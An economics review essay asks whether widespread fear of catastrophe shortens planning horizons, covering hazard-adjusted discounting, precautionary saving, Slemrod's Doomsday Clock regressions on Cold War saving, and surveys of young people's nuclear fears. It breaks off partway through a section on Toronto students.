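# Does Widespread Belief in Imminent Catastrophe Shorten Societies' Planning Horizons?

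## Planning horizons and how fear of catastrophe could change them

A planning horizon is how far into the future a person or institution considers benefits when deciding what to do now. A 25-year-old who pays into a pension is planning for benefits forty years away. People who train as doctors, raise children or found universities also give something up now for returns that come decades later. If many people thought the world might soon end, or change so much that their plans became pointless, they might do less of this.

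The expected change can also be a welcome one. In January 2026, Elon Musk told podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robots would by then have made goods abundant (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, 2026). Someone who expected the world to end could give the same advice.

People may not take such advice, and fear may not shorten their planning horizons. Worry about the future has long been a reason to save. It can also lead people to work to prevent what they fear, which is a long-term project. And many people who tell pollsters that the end is near keep paying their mortgages.

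People and institutions also set their horizons differently. A person's horizon depends on temperament, how long they expect to live and how much they care what happens to their children after their death. An institution's depends on the rules that set the length of its budgets, the terms of its officers and, where it formally appraises projects, its discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a future benefit loses weight in a present decision. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that British officials use to compare public projects, sets this rate at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. At these rates, a benefit in year 60 still carries about 15 percent of its full weight. Officials who fear nuclear war must still use these rates, so a population can become fearful while its institutions keep their horizons.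 The opposite can also happen, if frightened ministers cut programmes with distant benefits while households keep saving.

### How a yearly hazard shortens the horizon

Suppose that some event would wipe out a future benefit entirely. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The benefit survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and t years with probability (1 − h)^t. If r is the ordinary discount rate, a benefit of size B in year t is worth today

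B × (1 − h)^t / (1 + r)^t

The ordinary discount rate r and the yearly hazard h combine into a single rate of (1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1, or about r + h when h is small. A person with an ordinary rate of 3 percent who comes to fear a 1 percent yearly hazard should behave like someone with a 4 percent rate.

| Yearly hazard | Chance that a benefit due in 10 years arrives | In 30 years | In 50 years | Combined rate, if the ordinary rate is 3% | Years until a benefit's weight falls to one tenth |
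|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 78 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 4.0% | 58 |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% | 6.2% | 38 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% | 14.4% | 17 |

The one-tenth cut-off in the last column is arbitrary, but it lets us convert rates into horizons, and a 3 percent hazard roughly halves the horizon measured this way. Polls and headlines rarely give risks per year, and the annual figures can be surprising. A one-in-five chance of catastrophe within 30 years equals a hazard of only about 0.7 percent a year. An even chance within ten years equals 6.7 percent a year, and if that hazard persists, a thirty-year plan has a one-in-eight chance of being completed before the catastrophe.

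How much fear of catastrophe shortens planning horizons depends largely on how patient people already were. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33 percent a year, compared with the roughly 5 percent that macroeconomists use. At 33 percent, a benefit eight years away has a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, and adding a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe shortens those eight years by only about three months. Fear of catastrophe should therefore change behavior most among people who already plan far ahead.

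Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, used the same weighting in a household model to argue that the nuclear threat had reduced American saving. The model weights the household's enjoyment of consumption in each period by the chance that the household is still alive. It weights the satisfaction of leaving a bequest in the same way, because war would kill the heirs too. As the chance of war rises, the household moves consumption from later years to earlier ones. War would also destroy buildings and machines, so Slemrod applied the same weighting to the returns on investment, which reduces the value of long-lived projects most. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent, a 3 percent annual hazard of war takes 14 percent off the value of a machine that earns a steady return for ten years, and 40 percent off a bridge that earns one for fifty.

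In the British guidance, one percentage point of HM Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate is a term of this kind, an allowance for "catastrophic risk" that covers events such as natural disasters and includes a small premium for economy-wide risk. The UK government concludes in a policy paper on the rate that a high value for this allowance means society should consume relatively more in the near term. Without the one-point allowance, a benefit in year 30 would have a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.36.

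### Spending, saving and prevention

All this assumes that the event leaves nothing behind. Many feared events would leave people alive but poorer, and that prospect gives them a reason to save more rather than less. *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth* (Carroll and Kimball, 2006) defines precautionary saving as the extra saving people do because they know their future income is risky. *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) shows that risk aversion is enough to produce such saving when the risk is purely one of loss. Ventura and Horioka take a person with equal incomes in two periods, no interest and no impatience, and add some chance of losing part of the second income. Anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that each extra pound matters less the more they have, will then save something, because a pound does more good if income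 has fallen.

A small calculation shows how the two motives differ. Suppose a person earns 100 now and 100 later, and values every doubling of consumption equally. With a 10 percent chance that the later income falls to 50, the best plan is to save about 4.4. If the 10 percent chance is instead that the person will be dead, the best plan is to borrow about 5.3 and spend it now. The probability is the same in both cases, but whether the person saves or borrows depends on whether they expect to be alive afterwards.

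Expectations about AI can either encourage or discourage saving. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a sudden AI-driven jump in output in which total consumption rises but the ordinary household's share of it falls, because the owners of AI firms take more. To use invented figures, if output doubles while the household's share drops from 60 to 20 percent, the household ends up a third poorer. It cannot fully insure itself by buying stocks, because only part of the AI sector is publicly traded. Someone who expected this future would have good reason to save, unlike someone who believed Musk.

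Researchers disagree about how strong the precautionary motive is. Carroll and Kimball report estimates that it accounts for a few percent of household wealth in Italy and 20 to 50 percent in the United States. They think this gap is too wide to reflect real differences between the two populations.

In official discounting, too, disaster risk can be a reason to raise or lower the rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that HM Treasury commissioned but that does not state its policy, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend cutting the risk-free discount rate by half a percentage point because the prospect of severe downturns makes people want to save. They would keep the one-point addition for ordinary projects, but on the grounds that most projects bring the greatest benefits when the economy is doing well. For projects whose benefits come in a disaster, such as pandemic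 preparedness, they recommend a rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3. At the lower rate, a benefit of £100 in year 30 is worth £64 today instead of £41. On this reasoning, the chance of disaster is a reason to give the future more weight, provided that people survive to benefit.

People can also spend money to prevent the event. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a population that cares only about itself should spend to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. The ratio of prevention spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious values, assuming that the risk is 1 percent, that it falls by 0.01 percent of its level if everyone spends 1 percent more on prevention,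 and that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. These values give a ratio of 1.8 percent. In the full model, with Jones's central assumptions and a risk about ten years away, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP. It falls to zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### Survival, heirs, dates and efficacy

Someone who expects to die in the catastrophe may still save for heirs, but this bequest motive depends on the heirs surviving. Growiec and Prettner separate m, the yearly chance of one's own death, from M, the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m). The head of a family whose births just replace its deaths gives it a weight of 1 − M, because a child will enjoy whatever the parent did not live to use. If m is 2 percent and M is 1 percent, the selfish person's discount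 rate is about 3 percent and the family's is 1 percent. If M rises to 3 percent, both rates rise by about two percentage points, which triples the family's. If m rises instead and births keep pace, the family's rate does not change. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a fear of extinction should shorten horizons at least as much as an equal fear for one's own life, which makes people who learn they have a fatal illness a useful comparison.

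Knowing the date of a catastrophe changes which plans people should cut. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if everyone knows that the end will come in year T, the threat adds nothing to the discount rate before T, and nothing after T counts. A person certain that the end will come in ten years should keep providing for year nine but drop every plan for year eleven. A person who fears a constant 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year should scale back all plans, next year's a little and thirty-year plans almost to zero.

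Whether people respond to a feared catastrophe by spending now or by investing in prevention should depend on perceived efficacy, the belief that their own or collective action can prevent it. The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title arises when people lack this belief. A higher perceived risk makes them more impatient, so they invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including safety measures. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk. Jones's calculation falls entirely under that exception, since the right budget would be zero if spending had no effect on the risk. An earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), describes a benevolent planner who would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid even small risks of extinction.

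Unlike the planner, a single citizen can hardly change the risk by donating, even though the state may be able to reduce it. Someone can therefore think prevention is well worth 5 percent of national income and still sensibly spend their own money on a holiday.

Survey evidence fits the idea that the content of the belief matters as well as its strength. For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans after pilot studies with 2,079 people. They asked how near the end is, whether humans or divine forces will cause it, how much influence people feel they have, and whether the outcome will be good or bad. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, respondents who thought the end was near and caused by humans supported more extreme action against global risks, while those who thought divine forces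 controlled it were less inclined to support prevention. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who see a role for themselves and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. These findings are about attitudes, however, and supporting a measure in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice.

### Stated fear and revealed belief

Economists distinguish what people say they expect from their revealed belief, which is what they show they expect through their choices when something is at stake. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a blog essay, cites an Ipsos poll of May 2012 in which 8 percent of respondents around the world named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay, and the essay infers that these respondents did not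 really believe the world would end.

For a date seven months off, that is a fair inference, although the essay offers no data on what the 8 percent did. The inference is weaker for vaguer fears. Banks do not lend more to customers who expect catastrophe, and payroll deductions for a pension continue until someone stops them. People who are unsure whether catastrophe will come also still have reason to save. Suppose again that every doubling of consumption is worth the same to a person, but that they will have no income in old age. If they are sure of living that long, they should save half their earnings. If they put the chance at only one in five, they should still save a sixth. Such a person could truthfully tell a pollster that they expect catastrophe and still pay into a pension.

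Evidence of a shortened horizon therefore has to start from choices in which people give something up, such as emptying a savings account, abandoning a degree or putting off a birth. Researchers also need a comparison group, since saving, schooling and births all move with wages, prices and laws. They often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Carroll and Kimball describe a good example from research on income risk. Before the Berlin Wall fell, East German civil servants faced about as much income uncertainty as other East Germans. Unification made most people's incomes far less certain, but the civil servants were given essentially the same safe jobs in the merged state. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that saving rates rose sharply among most East Germans but not among the civil servants. In West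 Germany, where cautious people had been free to choose safe jobs, civil servants and others saved at much the same rates, so a simple comparison there would not have revealed the precautionary motive for saving.

Nuclear war or human extinction threatens everybody, so it is hard to find an unexposed group for comparison. Researchers have to work with differences of degree, such as distance from a likely target, age or religious conviction. They can also use timing, because a change in planning horizons caused by fear should fade when the fear does, whereas one caused by a slow trend in incomes or education would continue.

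If average saving stays flat, that proves little either way. Half of a population could be spending its savings because it expects to die, while the other half saves more because it expects to be poor. A single household can also do both. Slemrod noted that people who fear a war may plan to retire earlier, which requires them to save faster, or may build a bomb shelter.

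## Nuclear fear and household saving, 1948–1993

Nuclear war suits a test of this theory because many people expected it to happen and to kill them. In an Associated Press and NBC News poll released in December 1981, 76 percent of Americans said war was likely within a few years. Between the mid-1950s and 1973, 60 to 75 percent told pollsters that an enemy would use hydrogen bombs against the United States if there were a world war. In 1963, 89 percent put their chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or worse. Slemrod collected these figures, combined them with the share of people who expected a world war, and concluded that between a quarter and a half of Americans may have thought a nuclear war likely within five years.

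If they acted on what they told pollsters, Americans should have saved less when the fear grew and more when it eased.

### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

To test this, Slemrod needed a measure of fear for every year since the war. Pollsters had often asked about war, but never with the same question over the whole period, so Slemrod used the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed since 1947. The magazine's board moves the hands towards midnight when it thinks the danger of nuclear war has grown. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight. The board moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, and to two in 1953, after both superpowers had developed hydrogen bombs. It set the clock at twelve minutes in 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, and again in 1972, after the first agreement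 to limit strategic arms.

Slemrod compared these clock settings with the net private saving ratio from 1948 to 1979. This ratio is the combined saving of households and companies as a share of disposable income plus the profits that companies retain. He used a regression to estimate the relationship while holding income, wealth and unemployment constant. Each minute further from midnight was associated with a saving ratio about 0.17 percentage points higher. Moving the clock from twelve minutes to two, the widest swing of the period, was associated with a drop of 1.7 points, a sixth of the average ratio of 10.2 percent.

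Slemrod also tried three variants. A five-year average of the clock gave a similar result. The other two multiplied the clock's reading by the size of the Soviet long-range missile and bomber force, on the reasoning that a war in 1979 would have killed far more Americans than one in 1950. These two fitted the data better and gave much larger effects. With the 1979 arsenal, moving the clock five minutes closer to midnight would cut the saving ratio by 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 points using the clock alone.

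A fivefold gap between two measures of the same fear is a bad sign, and its cause is fairly clear. The clock stood much further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, but Americans saved no more, so the plain clock fits the saving data badly. Accounting for the growth of the Soviet arsenal resolves this mismatch, but so might accounting for anything else that grew steadily over those years and discouraged saving, such as the value of the pensions Americans expected from the government.

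In the journal version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod added an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found that saving fell as the threat rose. Slemrod considered none of these tests conclusive.

### How much the clock can show

The board moved the clock only eight times in the 32 years of the sample, so the regression compares nine periods rather than 32 separate years. With so few periods, a single long boom can produce the whole pattern, and the clock stood at twelve minutes to midnight from 1964 to 1967, when American incomes were growing unusually fast. Slemrod took the small number of moves as a reason to think that the true effect was larger, because a crude measure usually weakens a correlation. That is right if the errors in the measure are random.

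The clock also reflects the judgment of a magazine's board, which preferred rare, large moves that would attract attention. The board left the hands at seven minutes to midnight throughout 1960, 1961 and 1962, so Slemrod's data show the same level of fear in the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis as in 1960. By contrast, Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that Americans' concern about a third world war rose with threats, troop movements and crises between the big powers, and fell when things were calm.

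In the two regressions that used the plain clock, the errors in neighbouring years were also correlated, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A standard test for this gave a value of about 1.2, where 2 means no correlation. Slemrod corrected for the problem and found effects of similar size, although one of them was then significant only at the 10 percent level. Three of the four measures of fear remained significant when the age structure of the population, taxes on capital and defence spending were added.

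Hendershott and Peek (1984), in *Household Saving*, tested the clock more rigorously. They argued that the official figures measured saving badly. Government statisticians counted a new car as consumption, although it lasts for years, and treated contributions to public employees' pensions as a tax. They also counted as income the part of interest payments that only made up for inflation. Hendershott and Peek corrected the figures for 1952 to 1982 and studied year-to-year changes instead of levels, which guards against inferring cause and effect from two series that both drift over time.

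On the corrected figures, a ten-minute move of the clock away from midnight raised household saving by almost one percentage point. This was a little under half of Slemrod's estimate at the time and was not statistically significant. Hendershott and Peek called it weak evidence. They also worked out how much each influence had contributed to the large swings in saving since the early 1950s.

| Percentage points of the corrected saving rate | 1953–54 to 1960–61 | 1960–61 to 1968 | 1968 to 1974–75 | 1974–75 to 1981–82 |
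|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | −3.9 | +4.1 | −0.3 | −7.0 |
| Due to wealth relative to income | −3.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −3.7 |
| Due to an ageing population | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Due to the Doomsday Clock | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Due to everything else | +0.2 | +3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

People save less when the value of their houses and shares rises faster than their incomes. This reduced saving far more than nuclear fear did in the 1950s and late 1970s. Hendershott and Peek attribute most of the rise in saving in the 1960s to fast income growth. The easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis accounts for 0.7 points of that 4.1-point rise.

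In a later paper with data up to 1985, Hendershott and Peek found that the estimated effect of nuclear fear depended heavily on how saving was measured. With official personal saving, the coefficient on Slemrod's nuclear variable was 0.0049 and highly significant. With corrected saving, it fell by nearly three-quarters to 0.00134 and was only marginally significant. Most of the apparent effect in the official data therefore seems to have come from inflation and pensions, though the remaining effect still had the sign Slemrod predicted.

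### Fear and saving in twenty countries

Comparing countries at one time avoids the problem of series that drift over time. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1988) makes this comparison, and uses opinion polls instead of the clock to measure fear. Gallup's affiliates in up to 33 countries had asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. In 1986, 49 percent of Americans put the chance at 50 percent or more, tying with black South Africans for the highest share in the survey. The figure was 20 percent in Britain, 18 percent in West Germany, where such a war might well have started, and 15 percent in Japan. Among rich countries, the United States also had one of the lowest saving rates and Japan one of the highest.

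Slemrod compared this measure of fear with average net private saving in twenty OECD countries in 1981–84. Before controlling for other factors, a country where ten percentage points more of the public expected war saved 2.5 points less of its income. The gap rose to 4.1 points after controlling for income growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the number of older men still working. In the journal version, Slemrod (1990) reported the same 4.1-point gap for nineteen countries.

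This effect is very large, but it depends on how the countries are weighted. Slemrod gave populous countries more weight, reasoning that an average over many people is less erratic. The United States and Japan together had nearly half the population of the twenty countries. When Slemrod weighted every country equally, the estimate fell by almost half, to 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure could easily be zero. But dropping the United States while keeping the population weights left the estimate at 4.3 points and clearly significant.

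Fear of war and saving are only loosely related in the raw figures. Swedes, Norwegians and Finns were less afraid of war than most and also saved little, between 9.5 and 11.8 percent. Japan fits the expected pattern of more fear and less saving worse than the 1986 poll suggests. In 1981–84, 38 percent of Japanese with an opinion thought the chance of war was at least even, the sixth-highest share of the twenty countries. With each country weighted equally and nothing else held constant, the correlation between fear and saving in Slemrod's figures is about −0.2, and it is close to zero without the United States.

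The estimates for the control variables were also unstable. An earlier study by the economist Martin Feldstein found that all five influenced saving in twelve countries. In Slemrod's sample, none had a detectable effect until Slemrod added fear to the equation, and then only the share of old people did. Slemrod reported that any one of several changes, such as using newer data or a different set of countries, was enough to overturn Feldstein's results. An equation with twenty observations and such unstable estimates does not offer much support for a large effect of fear.

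Slemrod's paper also describes an unpublished 1985 study by Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, and Miles Lackey. In several advanced countries, they found no consistent relation between saving and fear of war at the national level. But in a survey of American voters, they found that among people who saved anything, those who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less. Russett and Lackey thought the survey was the better evidence because it linked each person's fear to that person's saving.

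### Asking the savers themselves

Russett and Slemrod then designed a survey together to test the link between fear of nuclear war and saving. By that time the fear was fading. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 percent, and by 1989 that share had fallen to 29 percent. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992) is based on telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. Their saving had risen less or fallen more than other people's, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. All three relations held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between respondents.

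This survey provides the best evidence in the series. Everyone in it lived in the same economy in the same year, so inflation, share prices and the size of the Soviet arsenal cannot explain why some saved less than others. Errors in measuring the national saving rate are also a much less plausible explanation for the result.

It still has two weaknesses. First, people who expect nuclear war may be gloomier, less patient or feel less in control of their lives than their neighbours, and any of these traits could reduce saving. Controlling for psychological differences helps only with the traits that the interviewers measured. Second, people reported their saving in the same telephone interview as their views on war, and someone in a bleak mood may exaggerate both the danger and how bad the family finances are. Bank records would have been better evidence of whether people acted on their beliefs.

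Between April and October 1990 the American economy slid into recession and Iraq invaded Kuwait, so some people who feared war were probably also worried about their jobs. But people who worry about their jobs have a reason to save as a precaution, which should have made the fearful save more, so the dates of the interviews matter less than they might seem to.

Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, re-examined the national figures using a series of American public opinion polls on nuclear war going back to the 1940s. This fixed the main flaw in Slemrod's first study. They kept the Doomsday Clock as a measure of elite opinion. Expectations of war significantly reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993. The qualification matters because a steady response to fear should appear in every part of the period in which fear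 changed enough to be measured, whereas a coincidence of trends would appear in only some parts.

### How much should people who expected war have saved?

Slemrod's paper of 1982 includes a small model for judging whether an effect of 1.7 points is believable. A person lives for two periods of about thirty years each and earns four-fifths of their lifetime income, in present value, in the first. Between the periods, savings double in value, which is an interest rate of about 2.3 percent a year. The person gives satisfaction in the second period three-quarters of the weight of satisfaction in the first. There is a chance p that a nuclear war will kill them before the second period begins. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to this person, the best plan is to spend

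C₁ = W / (1 + 0.75 × (1 − p))

in the first period, where W is lifetime income. With no risk of war, the person spends 57.1 percent of W. First-period income is 80 percent of W, so they save the remaining 22.9, which is 28.6 percent of that income. With a 10 percent chance of war they spend 59.7 percent of W and save 25.4 percent of their income. The risk has lowered their saving ratio by 3.2 points. (The ratios are far above the national average because the model looks only at people of working age and leaves out the retired, who spend their savings.)

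The answer depends on how willing people are to move spending from one period of life to another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 in the example above, and lower for people who dislike lean periods. The table shows how many percentage points the saving ratio falls under Slemrod's assumptions.

| Elasticity of substitution | 5% chance of war within 30 years | 10% chance | 20% chance |
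|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Slemrod's printed figures for the two lower elasticities are somewhat higher than the model's formula gives (for example, 2.0 points instead of 1.5 in the middle of the table), but this does not affect the argument. An effect of 1.7 points is well within the range. At an elasticity of 1, it corresponds to a change of about 5.5 percentage points in the chance of a fatal war within thirty years, or roughly 0.2 percent a year.

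That is tiny compared with what people told pollsters. An even chance of war within ten years means a risk of 6.7 percent a year, which leaves a one-in-eight chance of living another thirty years if the war is certain to kill. Someone who really believed this and followed Slemrod's model would save nothing and borrow 14 percent of their income to spend. Someone who expected a 50 percent chance of surviving the war would still cut their saving from 28.6 percent of income to 12 percent.

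Between a quarter and a half of Americans may have held such expectations for much of the Cold War, yet in the clock regression the country's saving fell by a sixth at most. Americans as a group saved as though the danger were real but small. One possible explanation is that many respondents said "50–50" when they meant they had no idea. Others may have believed in the danger without considering it when planning their pensions, been unable to borrow more, or kept saving in case the war did not come.

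The comparison between countries has the opposite problem, because the effect it implies is implausibly large. If ten more believers in every hundred people lower national saving by 4.1 percent of income, then each believer must save a share of income about 41 points lower than a non-believer's, assuming that the two earn the same and that companies do not react. The model gives almost the same gap, 43 points, for people who take a 50 percent chance of war literally, but this agreement is a reason to doubt the estimate. In 1981–84, 54.5 percent of Americans with an opinion put the chance of war at half or more, and the country saved 9.6 percent of its income. For a 41-point gap to fit these figures, the other Americans would have had to save about 32 percent of their income while the believers spent 9 percent more than they earned. Half of the country was not overspending like this because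 it expected war. The estimate more likely reflects other differences between countries that went along with fear of war.

Slemrod also suggested that nuclear fear might help explain the well-known puzzle of why consumers discount future savings so heavily. The economist Jerry Hausman had found that people discounted savings on their electricity bills at about 20 percent a year when choosing between cheap appliances and more expensive ones that used less electricity. Fear of war can account for only part of that rate. If a person with an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent came to believe there was an even chance of a fatal war within ten years, their combined rate would rise to about 10 percent.

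### After the fear had passed

If fear of war had been holding saving down, saving should have recovered when the Cold War ended. Slemrod also made a forecast in his first paper. The board had moved the clock from nine minutes to midnight in 1979 to four in January 1981, and on the plain clock estimate this should have lowered the private saving ratio by 0.8 points. Sheshinski and Tanzi report in *An Explanation of the Behavior of Personal Savings in the United States* that the personal saving rate fell from 7.5 percent in 1981 to 5.4 percent in 1983, and averaged only 4 percent in 1985–88. This drop was much larger than Slemrod's forecast, and Sheshinski and Tanzi explain it without reference to war. They point to the large share of American wealth that belonged to people over 65, who received more than half of all interest income, as the reason saving fell despite high interest rates.

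The end of the Cold War was a sharper test of the estimates. The board set the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight in 1984, then moved it back to six in 1988, ten in 1990 and seventeen in 1991, the furthest from midnight it had ever been. The estimates give very different predictions for a move of fourteen minutes.

| Estimate | Predicted rise in the saving rate |
|---|---|
| Hendershott and Peek, corrected saving, 1984 | about 1 point |
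| Slemrod, plain clock | about 2.3 points |
| Slemrod, clock multiplied by the Soviet arsenal of 1979 | about 11 points |

In the comparison between countries, saving was lower by 4.1 percent of income for every ten-point increase in the share of people who thought a world war was at least 50 percent likely. Among Americans, that share fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989, so if the same relationship held over time, saving should have risen by more than 9 percent of income.

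The personal saving rate in the government's national accounts edged up until 1992, then fell for most of the decade, and by 2000 was roughly half its 1992 level. This rules out the two largest estimates. The end of nuclear fear could still have raised saving by one or two points, because soaring share prices in the 1990s could have lowered it by much more. Hendershott and Peek had already shown that Americans save less when their wealth grows faster than their incomes.

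Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. Later economists have cited these studies more often than they have repeated them. Those who cite Russett and Slemrod include Robert Barro, who used the risk of rare disasters to explain the high returns on shares, and Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who studied the economic consequences of catastrophes. The saving regressions stop in 1993. Extending them to the present would require a different measure of fear, because since 2007 the *Bulletin*'s board has also considered climate change when setting the clock.

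## Young people's plans under the nuclear threat

Teenagers still have to decide whether to stay at school, train for a profession and start a family, decisions whose benefits come over forty or fifty years. Adults who save for retirement have already made most of their long-term decisions, so if fear of nuclear war shortened planning horizons, young people had the most long-term plans to give up. Psychologists and pollsters questioned tens of thousands of young people about the threat, mostly in the early 1960s and after 1978, but learned far more about their fears than about their actions.

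### The first surveys

In the summer of 1962, a few months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and a group of New York colleagues began studying whether children would bring up war without prompting. They asked the children how the world might be different in ten years and what they would wish for. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reported that 218 of the 311 children, or 70 percent, mentioned war or peace. They also wrote about moon trips, flying cars and robots, and nearly all wished for a long life and plenty of money.

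Escalona feared that the nuclear threat would stunt young people's development. On this view, adolescents give up the security of childhood because adult life offers attractions such as jobs, partners and chances to learn, and a disastrous future would not attract them in the same way. This is how developmental psychology would describe a shortened planning horizon. The pilot studies could not test the idea because Escalona's group recorded what the children expected, not what they planned or how they were doing at school. Escalona also warned that the samples were too limited to support conclusions even about New York City.

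The psychologist Milton Schwebel ran a separate survey after the Berlin crisis of 1961. Like Escalona, he found that many children were afraid and expected the bomb to go off, according to a 1984 opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson.

Research then almost stopped until 1977, when the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear technology. The Harvard psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed 1,143 high-school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. Most of the 1980 group thought nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it was likely. One student wrote that the threat sometimes made the end of life seem nearer than they would like.

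In a later review of the field, *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) listed the weaknesses of this study. The researchers had not chosen the schools systematically or asked the students to rank nuclear war against other worries. Because the questions were all about nuclear matters, the students also knew which answers interested the researchers.

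Leading questions may have greatly affected what young people told researchers. In 1983, Blackwell and Gessner surveyed teenagers in the American Deep South with a questionnaire that opened with two paragraphs on growing concern about the nuclear age. A third saw a great chance that humankind would destroy civilisation in their lifetime, and 42 percent said that this affected their plans moderately or a great deal. For *Canadian Adolescents' Concerns in the Nuclear Age* (1985), Harvey, Howell and Colthorpe put similar questions, without the introduction, to 133 pupils on Vancouver Island. Only 12 percent saw a great chance of destruction, and 33 percent said that it affected their plans moderately or a great deal. The two groups lived in different countries, so their answers may have differed even without the introduction. The Canadian pupils picked for interviews also expressed more gloom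 than the questionnaire had shown, and many were unsure how to plan for the future, or even why they should.

### Larger samples and disguised questions

Monitoring the Future, a yearly University of Michigan survey of American high school seniors, avoids most of these problems. Its researchers draw a random sample of about 130 schools in 48 states and ask about many subjects besides nuclear war. Each year from 1976 to 1982, between 16,700 and 18,900 students took part, at least 77 percent of those selected. Beardslee gives the following figures.

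| Share of high-school seniors | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who expected nuclear or biological annihilation of all mankind in their lifetime | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected it | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Frequent worry more than quadrupled among boys, while the expectation of annihilation grew by about half. Students who agreed that annihilation would probably come did not say when, and an 18-year-old could expect to live another fifty or sixty years. Most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

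Many young Europeans also expected nuclear war. In 1983, 52 percent of British teenagers aged 15 to 18 thought a nuclear war was quite or extremely likely in their lifetimes, and West German polls found that about half of those aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world.

In the spring of 1984, Gallup asked 514 American teenagers aged 13 to 18 more directly about their plans, and 49 percent said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on how they planned for the future. A quarter called the influence serious. This is the most direct evidence in Beardslee's review that the threat affected the plans of ordinary American teenagers, but it doesn't show how their plans changed. A teenager who joined a peace group, one who chose a college far from any likely target and one who dropped out of school could all have given the same answer.

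In the same poll, 51 percent thought a nuclear war somewhat likely in their lifetimes and 15 percent very likely. When Gallup surveyed teenagers again in early 2003, the figures were 47 and 19 percent (Lyons 2003, *Teen Views on War, Military Service*). The total was 66 percent both times, although by 2003 the Soviet Union had been gone for eleven years. The approaching war with Iraq may have replaced one fear with another. Still, if two-thirds of teenagers called nuclear war at least somewhat likely in such different years, many of them were probably expressing a general sense that the world is dangerous, and may not have been making a prediction they would use to plan a career.

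Other researchers hid their nuclear questions among ordinary ones. In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californian students aged 11 to 19 a list of 20 possible worries. According to Beardslee, nuclear war came third, after the death of a parent and bad grades, with 58 percent worried or very worried about it. More than half of the students expected a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union in their lifetimes, yet they worried more about their grades, which matter most to people who expect to apply for colleges and jobs. In Finland, 81 percent of 6,851 young people named war among their three greatest fears, but work and employment came first among the hopes listed by the whole group.

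### The most fearful and the least fearful

In April 1984, Sommers, Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 1,011 Toronto students aged 12 to 18 for *Children in fear of nuclear war* (1986). The nuclear threat made 28 percent of the students wonder whether they should ever marry and have children, and 24 percent felt some desire to live only for the present. One would expect these attitudes in people whose planning horizons had shortened.

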